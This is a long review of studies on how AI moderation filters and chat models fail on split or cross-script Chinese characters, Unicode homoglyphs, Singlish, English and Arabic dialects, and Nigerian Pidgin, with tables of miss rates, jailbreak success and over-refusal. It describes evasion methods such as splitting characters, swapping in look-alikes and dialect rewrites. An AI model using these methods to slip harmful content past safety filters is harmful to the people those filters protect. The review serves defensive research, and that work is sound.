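In an earlier test, *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also replaced simplified characters with traditional ones, such as 乐 with 樂. Readers rated those sentences 4.5 out of 5 for readability, compared with 3.5 for sentences with split characters. Traditional characters are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, so whether a character is unusual can depend on the place.

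Wang and colleagues took 980 short texts from three collections of Chinese posts, including the one by Yang and colleagues. Annotators labelled each text as hostile (an attack on a group), abusive (another kind of insult or threat), benign, or dependent on missing context. Hostile and abusive texts count as harmful. They also marked the words that determined each label. The team then altered only those words, only the rest of the text, or both. In a stricter set of 157 texts, the marked words and the rest of the text have equal numbers of replaceable characters.

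To check that people could still read the altered characters, two annotators looked at 572 of them one at a time and named the original in 99.13% of their answers. In a text, a reader of 力口油 must also work out that the first two characters are parts of one character. When the annotators compared the two methods on whole texts, they favoured the cross-script version in 148 of 200 pairs and the split version in 20.

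The labels are less certain. Before the annotators reviewed their differences, their agreement was only 0.333 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the three collections also consist partly or wholly of posts with disguised words, so some of the "original" texts already contain them.

### Missed harm and false alarms

The team instructed 12 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to act as moderators. It did not test dedicated guard models. Across 176,916 comparisons between an altered text and its original, the miss rate on harmful texts rose by 6.1 percentage points when the text was altered, and the false alarm rate on harmless texts rose by 4.7 points.

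| Part of the text altered | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions that stayed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Words that decide the label | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| The rest of the text | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |
| Average | 5.0 points | 75.7% |

Altering both the words that decide the label and the rest of the text raised the share of missed harmful texts by 12.5 points. Changes to the deciding words mattered more, but changes to the rest also had an effect.

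The last column makes the damage look larger than the middle one. The models matched the annotators' label on only about half of the unaltered texts, partly because confusing "hostile" with "abusive" counts as an error. Losing 24.3% of those correct decisions would by itself lower accuracy by about 12 points. Accuracy fell by only 5, so wrong decisions that became right must have offset about 7 points. Some decisions might also change if a model judged the same unaltered text twice, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often that happens. The net changes are therefore a better guide to the harm from alteration.

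### Whether models read the text and still miss the harm

Each model had to return a transcription of the text, the message it thought the writer meant, and a label. The team checked these in order and recorded the first one that was wrong. To pass, a transcription had to be 85% similar to the displayed text, and the recovered message 70% similar to the original.

| First error | Share of answers |
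|---|---|
| Transcription | 24.8% |
| Recovered message | 12.0% |
| Label | 32.8% |
| No error | 30.4% |

About a third of the answers therefore passed both reading checks but had the wrong label. The models also mislabelled about half of the unaltered texts, so the alterations may not have caused these errors. The label was right in 48% of the answers that passed both checks (30.4 out of 63.2), almost the same as for unaltered text, and the published figures imply about 40% for answers that failed a check. Most of the drop in accuracy seems to come from misreading, though the comparison is rough because the texts that models recovered may have been easier to judge.

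Some misreadings also pass the 70% threshold. In the printed example of a labelling error, the model's recovered message still splits 女权, the word for feminism, into 女木又, but it passed because most of the sentence matched.

### Warnings and extra training

A warning in the instructions that the text might contain disguised characters helped only slightly. On the stricter set, the average share of correct decisions that stayed correct rose from 83.6% to 84.6% for split characters and from 76.2% to 77.6% for cross-script ones. Some models gained more, such as GPT-5.5, whose share rose from 66.7% to 76.8% when the whole text had cross-script changes.

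Training can have a much larger effect, but it can also do harm. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on only ten altered examples. Its detection of toxic text rose from under 60% to over 98% for two kinds of alteration, but its false alarm rate on normal Chinese rose from 2% to over 30%. Native speakers who checked its answers found that it still did not understand the altered text, so it had apparently become more likely to label any text toxic.

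### Unicode normalization

Software can also repair the text before a model reads it. Unicode can encode some characters in more than one way. For example, Å can be one code point, or an A followed by a separate code point for the ring. Normalization converts such variants to one standard form.

1. Break each character into its basic parts.
2. Put any accents and other marks in a fixed order.
3. Join the parts again wherever Unicode has a single character for them.

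NFD stops after the second step, and NFC includes the third. NFKD and NFKC work the same way but also replace stylistic variants with plain characters. The first two rows below follow examples from *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026), which describes a tool for comparing texts.

| Character | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Å | A + ring | Å | A + ring | Å |
| Decorative 𝔗 | 𝔗 | 𝔗 | T | T |
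| Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а |

NFKC can undo decorative lettering, but none of Unicode's four normalization forms turns Cyrillic а into Latin a, because Unicode treats them as different letters rather than two encodings of one letter. The *Security Issues FAQ* from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, illustrates the reason with capital B. The Latin letter becomes b in lower case, while the Greek one becomes β, so software could not determine which to use if both capitals shared one code. Whistler (2023) adds that older encodings already kept Latin, Greek and Cyrillic apart, and that merging them would have made old files hard to convert.

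When Creanga and Dinu applied NFKC to texts with 20% of their characters replaced, the detector still missed 41%. NFKC can also change meaning, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns in *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) against applying NFKC and NFKD blindly to arbitrary text.

### Mapping look-alikes to one letter

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Technical Standard 39, 2026) describes a method for connecting look-alikes. It uses a file that assigns each confusable character a representative, such as Latin c for Cyrillic с. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo puts the number of entries at about 6,565. For ordinary left-to-right text, the method has four steps.

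1. Convert the text to NFD.
2. Delete invisible characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its representative.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

The result is the text's skeleton. If two names have the same skeleton, a person could confuse them. A website can compare skeletons to stop someone from registering "paypal" with a Cyrillic а.

Creanga and Dinu used a smaller table of the same kind to rewrite the text itself before the detector read it, and the share of missed texts fell from 41% to 2%. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes another detector of AI-written text, also recommends replacing homoglyphs, but only when the detector is in use, because cleaning the training texts as well removed altered examples the detector could learn from.

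This works for English, where a Cyrillic letter inside a word is almost always out of place, but it can damage text from people who write in both alphabets. A Russian speaker might write "Убери сор after the party", meaning "Clear away the litter after the party". The table shows what happens if a filter replaces just five Cyrillic letters (а, е, о, р and с) with their Latin look-alikes.

| Original word | Meaning | After mapping | What the tokenizer receives |
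|---|---|---|---|
| Убери | clear away | Убepи | Three Cyrillic letters and two Latin ones |
| сор | litter | cop | The English word "cop" |
| after the party | after the party | after the party | No change |

The sentence looks the same on screen, but a model could now interpret it as a request to get rid of a police officer. The Unicode Consortium says that people should "definitely not" use the mapping to normalize names, because the result can be a jumble of scripts. Deleting invisible characters can also change a word's meaning. In Persian, one such character distinguishes a word meaning "a letter" from one meaning "names of".

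A more careful filter could replace letters only in words that mix alphabets. It would repair "paypal" written with a Cyrillic а and leave *сор* alone. But it would miss an English word spelled entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, as "scope" can be, and it would still alter deliberate mixtures such as "Toys-Я-Us". It also wouldn't restore split Chinese characters. Even if a filter turned カロ into 力口, the text would still have two characters where the writer meant one, 加.

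### Reading the text as an image

A model that accepts images can read the glyphs instead of the code points. Wang and colleagues gave ten of their models the same Chinese texts as images. The table shows the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after they altered the whole text, for six of the models and on average. Each share is based on only about 100 texts.

| Model | Split characters, as text | Split characters, as image | Cross-script, as text | Cross-script, as image |
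|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 55.9% | 62.8% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 58.2% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 57.6% | 43.3% | 52.5% |
| Average of all ten | 76.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 74.1% |

Images helped with cross-script changes, probably because カロ looks much like 加 even though their code points are unrelated. Images made split characters harder on average, since the model must recognize the parts and then join them. Differences between models were larger than either effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept over 90% of its correct decisions in every column, so a current model can handle this kind of writing without a special defence.

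The font can also matter. The team tried a second font on the two Intern models, with a warning about disguised characters in the instructions. For texts with cross-script changes throughout, the share of correct decisions that stayed correct fell from 76.5% to 63.3%.

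## Singlish and its safety filters

A filter can recognize every character correctly and still miss harm expressed in words or grammar absent from its training. Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, is a good example because researchers have built a local filter for it, tested general filters on it and trained a chat model to refuse harmful requests in it.

A harmless message in Singlish might read "Mama shop close already, we go makan lah, don't so kiasu." It means "The corner shop has closed, so let's go and eat. Don't be so afraid of missing out."

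| Part | Source |
|---|---|
| *mama* | Tamil for "uncle"; a mama shop is a small neighbourhood shop |
| *makan* | Malay for "eat" |
| *kiasu* | Hokkien, a Chinese language, literally "afraid to lose" |
| "close already" | Chinese grammar, in which a final word marks a completed action and the verb keeps one form |
| "don't so" | Chinese grammar, which needs no "be" before an adjective |
| *lah* | A particle for emphasis or a casual tone; linguists disagree about whether it is Malay or Chinese |

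Tamil has contributed far less to Singlish than Malay and the Chinese languages have, and mostly words rather than grammar. A single word can also combine languages, as in *chionging*, which adds the English ending "-ing" to a Chinese word for "rush" (Foo and Khoo, 2024, *LionGuard*).

### The first local filter

Foo and Khoo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They collected 8.9 million comments from a local forum and from Singaporean sections of Reddit. Few were unsafe, so they drew 69,000 texts from threads with offensive words or controversial topics and another 69,000 from everything else.

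Their seven risk categories combine those of existing filters with Singapore's rules for online content. Three language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and PaLM 2) labelled the 138,000 texts, using a prompt that explained local slang. The team dropped a fourth, Llama 2, because it labelled nearly everything unsafe. For example, it interpreted a comment about carrying po chai pills, a stomach remedy, on holiday as possibly sexual.

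LionGuard combines an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with a simple classifier that labels the text from those numbers. The team trained the classifier on the 72% of texts for which all three language models agreed. When three Singapore residents labelled each of 11,997 texts as safe or unsafe, they agreed less often than the models, with all three choosing the same label for only 52.9%.

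Foo and Khoo compared filters by precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags. Averaged over all possible thresholds, LionGuard scored 0.819, OpenAI's moderation filter 0.675, Perspective API 0.588 and Llama Guard 0.459. At the usual threshold, for every 1,000 unsafe texts, LionGuard catches 810 and wrongly flags about 476 safe ones, while OpenAI's filter catches 560 and wrongly flags about 197. LionGuard is better overall, but it catches more unsafe texts partly because it flags more texts.

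The same three language models also labelled the test texts, and were told to call a text toxic if there was a 50% chance that it was. Of the systems compared, only LionGuard had learned that standard, much as the *BanglaShield* classifier had learned its own test's labelling rules.

### Building a harder test

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, a test set built in three stages and named after a Singlish word for "extreme".

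1. **Generation.** The team took Singlish comments from forums and turned some into chatbot requests. One language model also wrote new texts to fool five existing filters, while another criticized its attempts. A person removed texts that made no sense or did not fit local usage.
2. **Labelling.** Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 examples. The team chose the three language models that agreed with them best and labelled all 1,341 texts by majority vote.
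3. **Translation.** Language professionals prepared 20 model translations each for Chinese, Malay and Tamil, choosing versions that kept the rudeness of the original. GPT-4o mini then translated the whole set with these as examples, giving 5,364 texts in all.

Reviewers rated the machine translations 3.83 out of 5 in Chinese, 4.09 in Malay and 2.49 in Tamil, so low Tamil scores may partly reflect poor translation.

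The table gives F1 scores for eight of the 13 guards. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R).

| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7% | 86.6% | 81.6% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5% | 54.2% | 65.9% | 73.8% | 63.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.8% | 53.1% | 52.8% | 46.8% | 51.9% |
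| WildGuard | 78.9% | 68.8% | 39.0% | 2.3% | 47.3% |
| DuoGuard | 42.3% | 58.2% | 36.2% | 43.5% | 45.0% |
| Perspective API | 37.8% | 50.5% | 24.3% | 1.0% | 28.4% |
| AWS Bedrock | 66.5% | 0.6% | 18.5% | 0.6% | 21.5% |

The other five averaged 69.5% (Google Model Armor), 66.2% (Azure), 51.6% (PolyGuard), 51.1% (OpenAI) and 31.7% (ShieldGemma).

Because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a filter that flagged everything would have a precision of 76.6%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 86.8%, which is higher than any guard's average. The test can show that a guard misses many unsafe texts, but a high score is little evidence that the guard lets harmless Singlish through.

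Chua and colleagues contrast WildGuard's score of 47.3% with its 86.1% on English benchmarks. Malay and Tamil account for most of the drop. WildGuard scored 78.9% in Singlish, which was also the best of the four languages for AWS Bedrock and Llama Guard 3. An English-based creole can be much easier for a filter built mainly for English than a language it hardly covers.

Some low scores reflect differences between a guard's categories and the benchmark's rather than a failure to understand Singlish. Llama Guard 3 scored 1.3% on Singlish insults, but its categories cover insults only as defamation. The test setup also helped the two best guards. The team gave gpt-oss-safeguard RabakBench's own categories as its policy, and counted texts that Qwen3Guard labelled only "controversial" as flagged. The attacks in the first stage targeted four of the 13 guards (OpenAI, AWS, Azure and Llama Guard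 3), which may make those four look worse.

The labelling instructions are strict, and swearing about a long queue counts as misconduct. Chua and colleagues criticize guards for treating a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the metro track as a sign of self-harm, since locals use it to express frustration. Yet their instructions list a sentence with that phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts, so the test may penalize a guard that understands the idiom.

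### How chat models respond

A filter that misses a harmful message matters less if the chat model behind it responds well. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SGToxicGuard, which tests six chat models on three tasks: replying to a hateful statement, filling in a blank in one with a social group or "I am not sure", and rewriting one as an engaging tweet. GPT-4o mini judged the replies and tweets. For the fill-in-the-blank task, the table shows how often the model named a group.

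| Model | Hateful replies, English / Singlish | Group named, English / Singlish | Hateful tweets, English / Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 0.3% / 0.1% | 18.5% / 30.2% | 10.2% / 17.6% |
| SeaLLM | 2.9% / 8.8% | 32.6% / 38.5% | 9.4% / 59.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.2% / 0.4% | 18.4% / 98.9% | 11.9% / 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% / 2.4% | 0.3% / 6.6% | 0.1% / 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% / 0.7% | 26.9% / 64.8% | 33.2% / 54.3% |
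| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% / 0.1% | 3.0% / 8.8% | 1.5% / 32.2% |

The models' ordinary replies were rarely hateful in either language, but the average rate of hateful tweets rose from 11% in English to 43% in Singlish. Training on Southeast Asian languages did not guarantee safety: SeaLLM, which had such training, had the highest rates of hateful replies and tweets in Singlish. SEA-LION, another regional model, did well until the researchers put two hateful sample replies in the prompt. Its rate of hateful replies then rose to 8.8% in English and 26.4% in Singlish.

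The comparison with English is inexact. The English prompts appear to come from HateCheck, an earlier test, and the Singlish prompts from its Singaporean adaptation, so the two sets may target different groups in different ways. Mistral's 98.9% also looks odd, because in Chinese, Malay and Tamil the model also filled over 90% of blanks with a racial group. It may simply have tended to pick one option on the list.

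### Training a model to refuse in Singlish

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tried to repair a slightly later version of SEA-LION. They placed forum texts from the LionGuard collection in prompts such as a request to continue a conversation between two Singaporeans. For harmful prompts, the good answers were refusals written by GPT-4o, and the bad ones were SEA-LION's original answers. Harmless prompts had only a good answer, which was SEA-LION's original one.

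This matters for the choice of method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of answers, so it could use only the harmful prompts. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only one answer with a label, good or bad, so it could use both kinds. For each answer, KTO calculates

r = log(probability in the trained model / probability in a frozen copy).

If training has doubled an answer's probability, r is about 0.69. KTO pushes r above a reference point for good answers and below it for bad ones. The reference point estimates how far the whole model has drifted from the copy. The push weakens as r moves further in the right direction.

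Lim and colleagues trained on 25,000 examples, half of them harmful, and tested on another 25,000. LionGuard judged whether answers were toxic.

| Training | Toxic answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
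| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the safety improvement. KTO then raised refusals of harmful prompts slightly without adding refusals of harmless ones, while DPO made the model refuse far too much. The last row shows that this difference came more from the training data than from the method. Without harmless prompts, KTO caused as much over-refusal as DPO. Similarly, the Arabic model ALLaM refused almost everything after training only on refusals. DPO might have done better if the team had written bad answers to harmless prompts, such as needless refusals.

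The abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the table shows a drop from 50.5% to 8.7%, which is an 83% reduction. Some of the remaining toxicity may be due to LionGuard's errors. After fine-tuning followed by KTO, the model refused 99.6% of harmful prompts, so at least 8.3% of answers were counted as both refusals and toxic. LionGuard may have flagged refusals that repeated the offensive words.

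The low rate of refusals for harmless texts is probably optimistic. The team used only 11 of its 21 prompt templates for harmless texts, because the others drew too many unsafe answers. If the test prompts follow the same division, a model could often refuse correctly just by recognizing the template. The harmless texts are also mostly everyday remarks, such as a question about where to look up one's salary, and few resemble harmful requests.

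The training partly carried over to English. On ToxiGen, a set of English statements about minority groups, toxic answers fell from 19.5% to 5.9% after fine-tuning and KTO. General ability fell by an average of 2.9% across six benchmarks, but nearly all of the loss was in following instructions, which dropped from 78.7 to 71.5. The other five scores barely changed or rose slightly. With KTO alone, the instruction score was 79.9, but the model refused fewer harmful prompts.

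### The filter now in use

Singapore's government has replaced LionGuard with LionGuard 2 on its internal AI safety platform (Tan, Chua et al., 2025). LionGuard 2 uses an OpenAI embedding model and a small classifier. The classifier has only 850,000 parameters and trains on 26,207 texts in under two minutes. GovTech has also released version 2.1 and a smaller "lite" version.

On recent local texts, LionGuard 2 scored an F1 of 77.0%, compared with 57.1% for AWS Bedrock, the best of its rivals. On RabakBench's Singlish texts it scored 88.1%, only slightly more than a filter would score by flagging every text. Both results favour LionGuard 2 somewhat, because the same three language models labelled its training data, its own test set and RabakBench.

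Performance on Tamil remains weak, at 66.6%. A version trained only on Singlish scored 50.9% on RabakBench's Tamil texts, and adding machine translations of the training data into Malay and Tamil lowered this to 23.1%. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translations lost the toxicity or the context of the originals.

GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* tests chat models on 50 harmful RabakBench prompts in four settings, including a career adviser and a physics tutor. The average refusal rate is 88%, which suggests that many models now recognize much of the harm in Singlish, but the score doesn't measure how often they refuse harmless prompts.

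### Dialect or local knowledge

A filter can fail on Singlish because it handles Singlish grammar poorly or because it lacks information about Singapore. One slur for Indian nationals comes from the initials of a trade agreement between Singapore and India. Someone could use it in a standard English sentence, and a filter whose training data didn't include the slur might treat it as only a reference to trade policy. In a few examples that Foo and Khoo examined, general filters missed local terms like this one but did better on offensive English words.

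Tan and colleagues report the largest measured effect. They trained classifiers of the same design on different data. The one trained only on Singaporean comments had an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for the one trained only on public English safety data and 81.5% for the one trained on both. Local data clearly helps, but the comments differ from the English data in grammar, slang, topics and source, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters most.

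Two other results suggest that grammar is not the main obstacle. Foo and Khoo gave their embedding model extra training on 500,000 unlabelled local comments, which should have made it more familiar with Singlish, but LionGuard's score fell slightly, from 0.819 to 0.794. In RabakBench, translation into Chinese, which removes Singlish grammar but keeps the meaning, raised the scores of the two best guards by only three to five points. Neither result is conclusive, because the extra training may have damaged the embeddings in other ways, and a translator may replace a local slur with a Chinese word that the guard already recognises.

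A direct test would vary grammar and local words separately, as in these harmless questions.

| Grammar | Without a local word | With a local word |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | Is there good food nearby? | Is there good makan nearby? |
| Singlish | Nearby got good food or not? | Nearby got good makan or not? |

If a filter failed mainly in the right-hand column, a regularly updated list of local terms might fix much of the problem. If it failed mainly in the bottom row, it would need training on Singlish sentences. None of the Singlish studies ran this test on harmful and harmless requests.

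## Dialects of English and Arabic, and Nigerian Pidgin

Dialect can cause a safety system to miss harm that it would catch in the standard language, or to block harmless speech that it would otherwise allow. The Singlish tests mostly measured missed harm. African American English has its own grammar, in which "she be working" means that she usually works. Research on it began with the blocking of harmless speech.

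*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the early findings. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect, so part of the bias came from the labels. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. These comparisons used different tweets for each variety, so differences in topic could explain some of the gap. Comparing messages with the same content in each variety avoids this problem.

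### One image request in six Englishes

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested the safety systems of image generators with such pairs. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests in Standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other varieties, including Chicano English, which developed in Mexican American communities. They then ran the requests through NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a request with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation filter. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests missed, then the share of harmless requests blocked.

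| Variety | NSFW-T (missed / blocked) | LatentGuard (missed / blocked) | OpenAI (missed / blocked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 28.4% / 15.6% | 62.7% / 3.8% | 70.0% / 0.2% |
| African American | 11.9% / 32.4% | 47.6% / 8.1% | 73.1% / 0.1% |
| Chicano | 23.9% / 43.8% | 54.8% / 2.8% | 71.8% / 0.2% |
| Singaporean | 25.9% / 21.3% | 58.1% / 8.6% | 71.5% / 0.3% |
| Indian | 30.6% / 15.7% | 65.4% / 1.3% | 70.2% / 0.2% |
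| Jamaican | 26.8% / 8.0% | 58.3% / 6.5% | 74.6% / 0.2% |

NSFW-T failed most clearly on Chicano English. It blocked harmless requests at a rate 28 percentage points higher than in standard English, but its block rate for harmful ones was only 4.5 points higher. In African American English, both rates rose by about the same amount. In Jamaican English, it blocked slightly fewer harmless requests and slightly more harmful ones.

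LatentGuard separated harmful requests from harmless ones better in African American English than in standard English. It caught 15 percentage points more of the harmful requests and blocked only 4 points more of the harmless ones. Kim and colleagues describe it as "over-flagging" harmful requests in dialect, but a filter is supposed to flag those. OpenAI's filter missed more harmful requests in all five dialects than in standard English, but the largest increase was 4.6 points. It already missed 70% in standard English, possibly because the requests describe harmful scenes and mostly don't contain abusive language.

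To test whether any unfamiliar text would have the same effect, the team added random typing errors to the standard requests until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured by an embedding model. The errors changed NSFW-T's rate of blocked harmless requests by less than half a point, so its reaction to Chicano and African American English is not a general reaction to odd text. The evidence for a dialect-specific effect is weaker for the other two filters. Typing errors alone accounted for 2.8 of the 4.6 points that OpenAI's filter lost in Jamaican English. They also raised LatentGuard's rate of blocked harmless requests by 2.5 to 5.2 points, while only three of the five dialects raised it, by 2.7 to 4.8 points.

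No native speakers checked the dialect versions. When another model translated them back into standard English, the meaning matched the original in 98.5% of pairs, but this doesn't show that anyone would write that way. The rewriting also added slang. NSFW-T scored a harmless request about a boy on a skateboard at 0.05 in standard English and 0.92 in a version that has him "doing a sick jump trick". The word "sick" may explain part of the increase.

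### Where the errors enter

Without safeguards, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced almost equally harmful pictures from standard-English and dialect prompts. Two image classifiers scored the pictures for harm, and each dialect's average scores were less than two points from the standard-English averages, which were as high as 51.

Kim and colleagues also tested two safeguards that act during image generation. PromptGuard adds a learned safety signal to the numbers that represent the text, and Safe Latent Diffusion steers the image away from harmful content. PromptGuard apparently spoiled the images for 20% of harmless requests in standard English and 40% to 50% in the dialects, while Safe Latent Diffusion spoiled under 1% in every variety. The team concludes that the errors arise when the system processes text. The measure is rough because it counts any large drop in how well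 the image matches the request, even one caused by a change in style or layout.

Safe Latent Diffusion is consistent across dialects partly because it has little effect. Among requests that produced harmful pictures without a safeguard, 54% to 66% of the dialect versions still did so with Safe Latent Diffusion, compared with 5% to 15% with PromptGuard.

The researchers then trained a classifier with NSFW-T's design on standard English only. The share of harmless requests it blocked differed between a dialect and standard English by 11.5 points on average. When 1% of the training data was in the five dialects, the difference fell to 0.1 points. This supports the coverage hypothesis and suggests that a small amount of dialect data could close the gap. But the harmless requests came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a separate collection, so this classifier, like the *BanglaShield*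 one, could have learned to recognize the source. Its accuracy of over 99.9% suggests that the test was easy.

### The same harmful prompts in Arabic dialects

In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's filter caught 27.7% of harmful requests in standard Arabic and 25.2% in Egyptian, with no significant change for harmless ones. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) tested chat models on a much larger paired set. They gathered 8,270 harmful prompts in standard Arabic and used Gemini 3.5 Flash to translate each into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. The guard model Qwen3Guard judged the answers, and those it labelled "controversial" count as harmful. The rates below weight 11 kinds of harm equally.

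| Model | Standard Arabic | Range over five dialects | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 5.8–8.3% | −0.8 on average |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.5–13.6% | +1.5 on average |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 24.1–26.6% | +3.9 on average |
| Qwen 3.8 | 1.3% | 3.4–5.9% | +2.0 to +4.6 |

Three of the four models did worse in dialect, and ALLaM's average change could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of dialect, since Karnak was less safe in standard Arabic than any other model was in any dialect.

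Requests that infringe copyright account for about two points of Qwen's average rise, at least half of it. Harmful answers to these requests rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%. Karnak's rise is more worrying, because its harmful answers about weapons of mass destruction rose from 42.9% to between 50.2% and 59.3%. ALLaM's fell in the same category, from 19.5% to between 7.4% and 14.3%.

The set has no harmless prompts, so lower rates could reflect more refusals of all prompts, harmful or not. That is plausible for ALLaM. In the study by Zbib and colleagues, it refused almost three times as many harmless prompts in Egyptian as in standard Arabic. Native speakers checked only 120 of the translations, all of them Egyptian.

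Judge models may also treat dialects differently. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) found that three models cited dialect as an influence on their toxicity ratings in 38.9% of cases for standard Arabic and 56.4% for Moroccan. This matters less for Abdelnasser and colleagues' study, because 98.5% of the answers that people checked were in standard Arabic, whatever the dialect of the prompt. Qwen3Guard's labels matched people's on 84.7% of those answers, and it caught 89.0% of the unsafe ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 23.4% and PolyGuard 6.7%, so a study that relied on either could have missed most of the unsafe answers.

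### Low rates on prompts by native speakers

For *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 24,051 prompts in standard Arabic and in the Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan dialects. The team sent 500 of these prompts to seven models to test their responses to harmful requests. GPT-5.2 judged between 0.20% (Qwen3.6-plus) and 4.60% (GPT-4o mini) of each model's answers unsafe.

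Taken at face value, these rates are evidence against a general safety gap for dialects. About half of the test set from which the team drew the prompts is in standard Arabic, and the team did not break down the results by dialect. But even if all 23 of GPT-4o mini's unsafe answers came from the roughly 260 dialect prompts, its unsafe rate on those prompts would be only about 9%.

The judge, GPT-5.2, is a bigger problem. A person relabelled 242 answers and agreed with it on 77.7% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.2 flagged only 60 of all 3,500 answers. Given that maximum, the agreement rate and kappa imply that the person judged 18% to 26% of the answers GPT-5.2 had passed in this sample to be unsafe. If the sample was typical, the real rate of unsafe answers is closer to 20% than to 2%. Zaghouani and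 colleagues do not explain how they chose the 242 answers, and the one annotator may have been strict, so the true figure is unknown. They acknowledge that the judge tends to miss unsafe answers.

The test therefore makes it unlikely that dialect bypasses refusals the way Zulu did on GPT-4 in 2023, but it can't rule out gaps of a few points like those in *SalamahBench*.

The team also trained a filter on the data, which missed about 2% of unsafe test prompts and blocked about 7% of safe ones. Its macro-F1 was 0.96 in standard Arabic and Syrian but 0.85 in Moroccan, although Moroccan had more training examples than Egyptian, which also scored 0.96. The high scores for Algerian (0.95) and Palestinian (0.97) are weak evidence that the filter can recognize unsafe prompts, because all the safe prompts in those dialects are about adult content and none of the unsafe ones are, so a filter could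 separate them by topic.

### Nigerian Pidgin compared with English

Nigerian Pidgin is a creole that takes most of its words from English. "I wan renew my passport, wetin I go do?" means "I want to renew my passport, what should I do?" In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Pidgin and Yoruba, which is unrelated to English. A native speaker translated the prompts into Pidgin, and a Yoruba linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba. For each language, two native speakers labelled a sample of about 120 answers from each model.

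| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, Pidgin | Attack success, Yoruba | Comprehension, English | Comprehension, Pidgin | Comprehension, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 50% | 55% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 74% | 68% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 82% | 50% | 8% |
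| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 99% | 87% | 8% |

Among answers that were not refusals, the rate of harmful content averaged 38% in English and 43% in Pidgin across the six models. The abstract instead reports the highest rate for any single model in each language, which was 63% in English and 50% in Pidgin. The higher English figure seems to contradict the claim that safety training carries over poorly to Nigerian languages, but it comes from one model, Aya 101.

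Attack success follows the same pattern, averaging 26% in English and 31% in Pidgin. It was higher in Pidgin for four models and lower for two. With so few answers per model, only the 15-point rises for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B are clearly larger than chance would produce. The results therefore support a gap in some models, but not the broad claim that safety learned in English fails to transfer.

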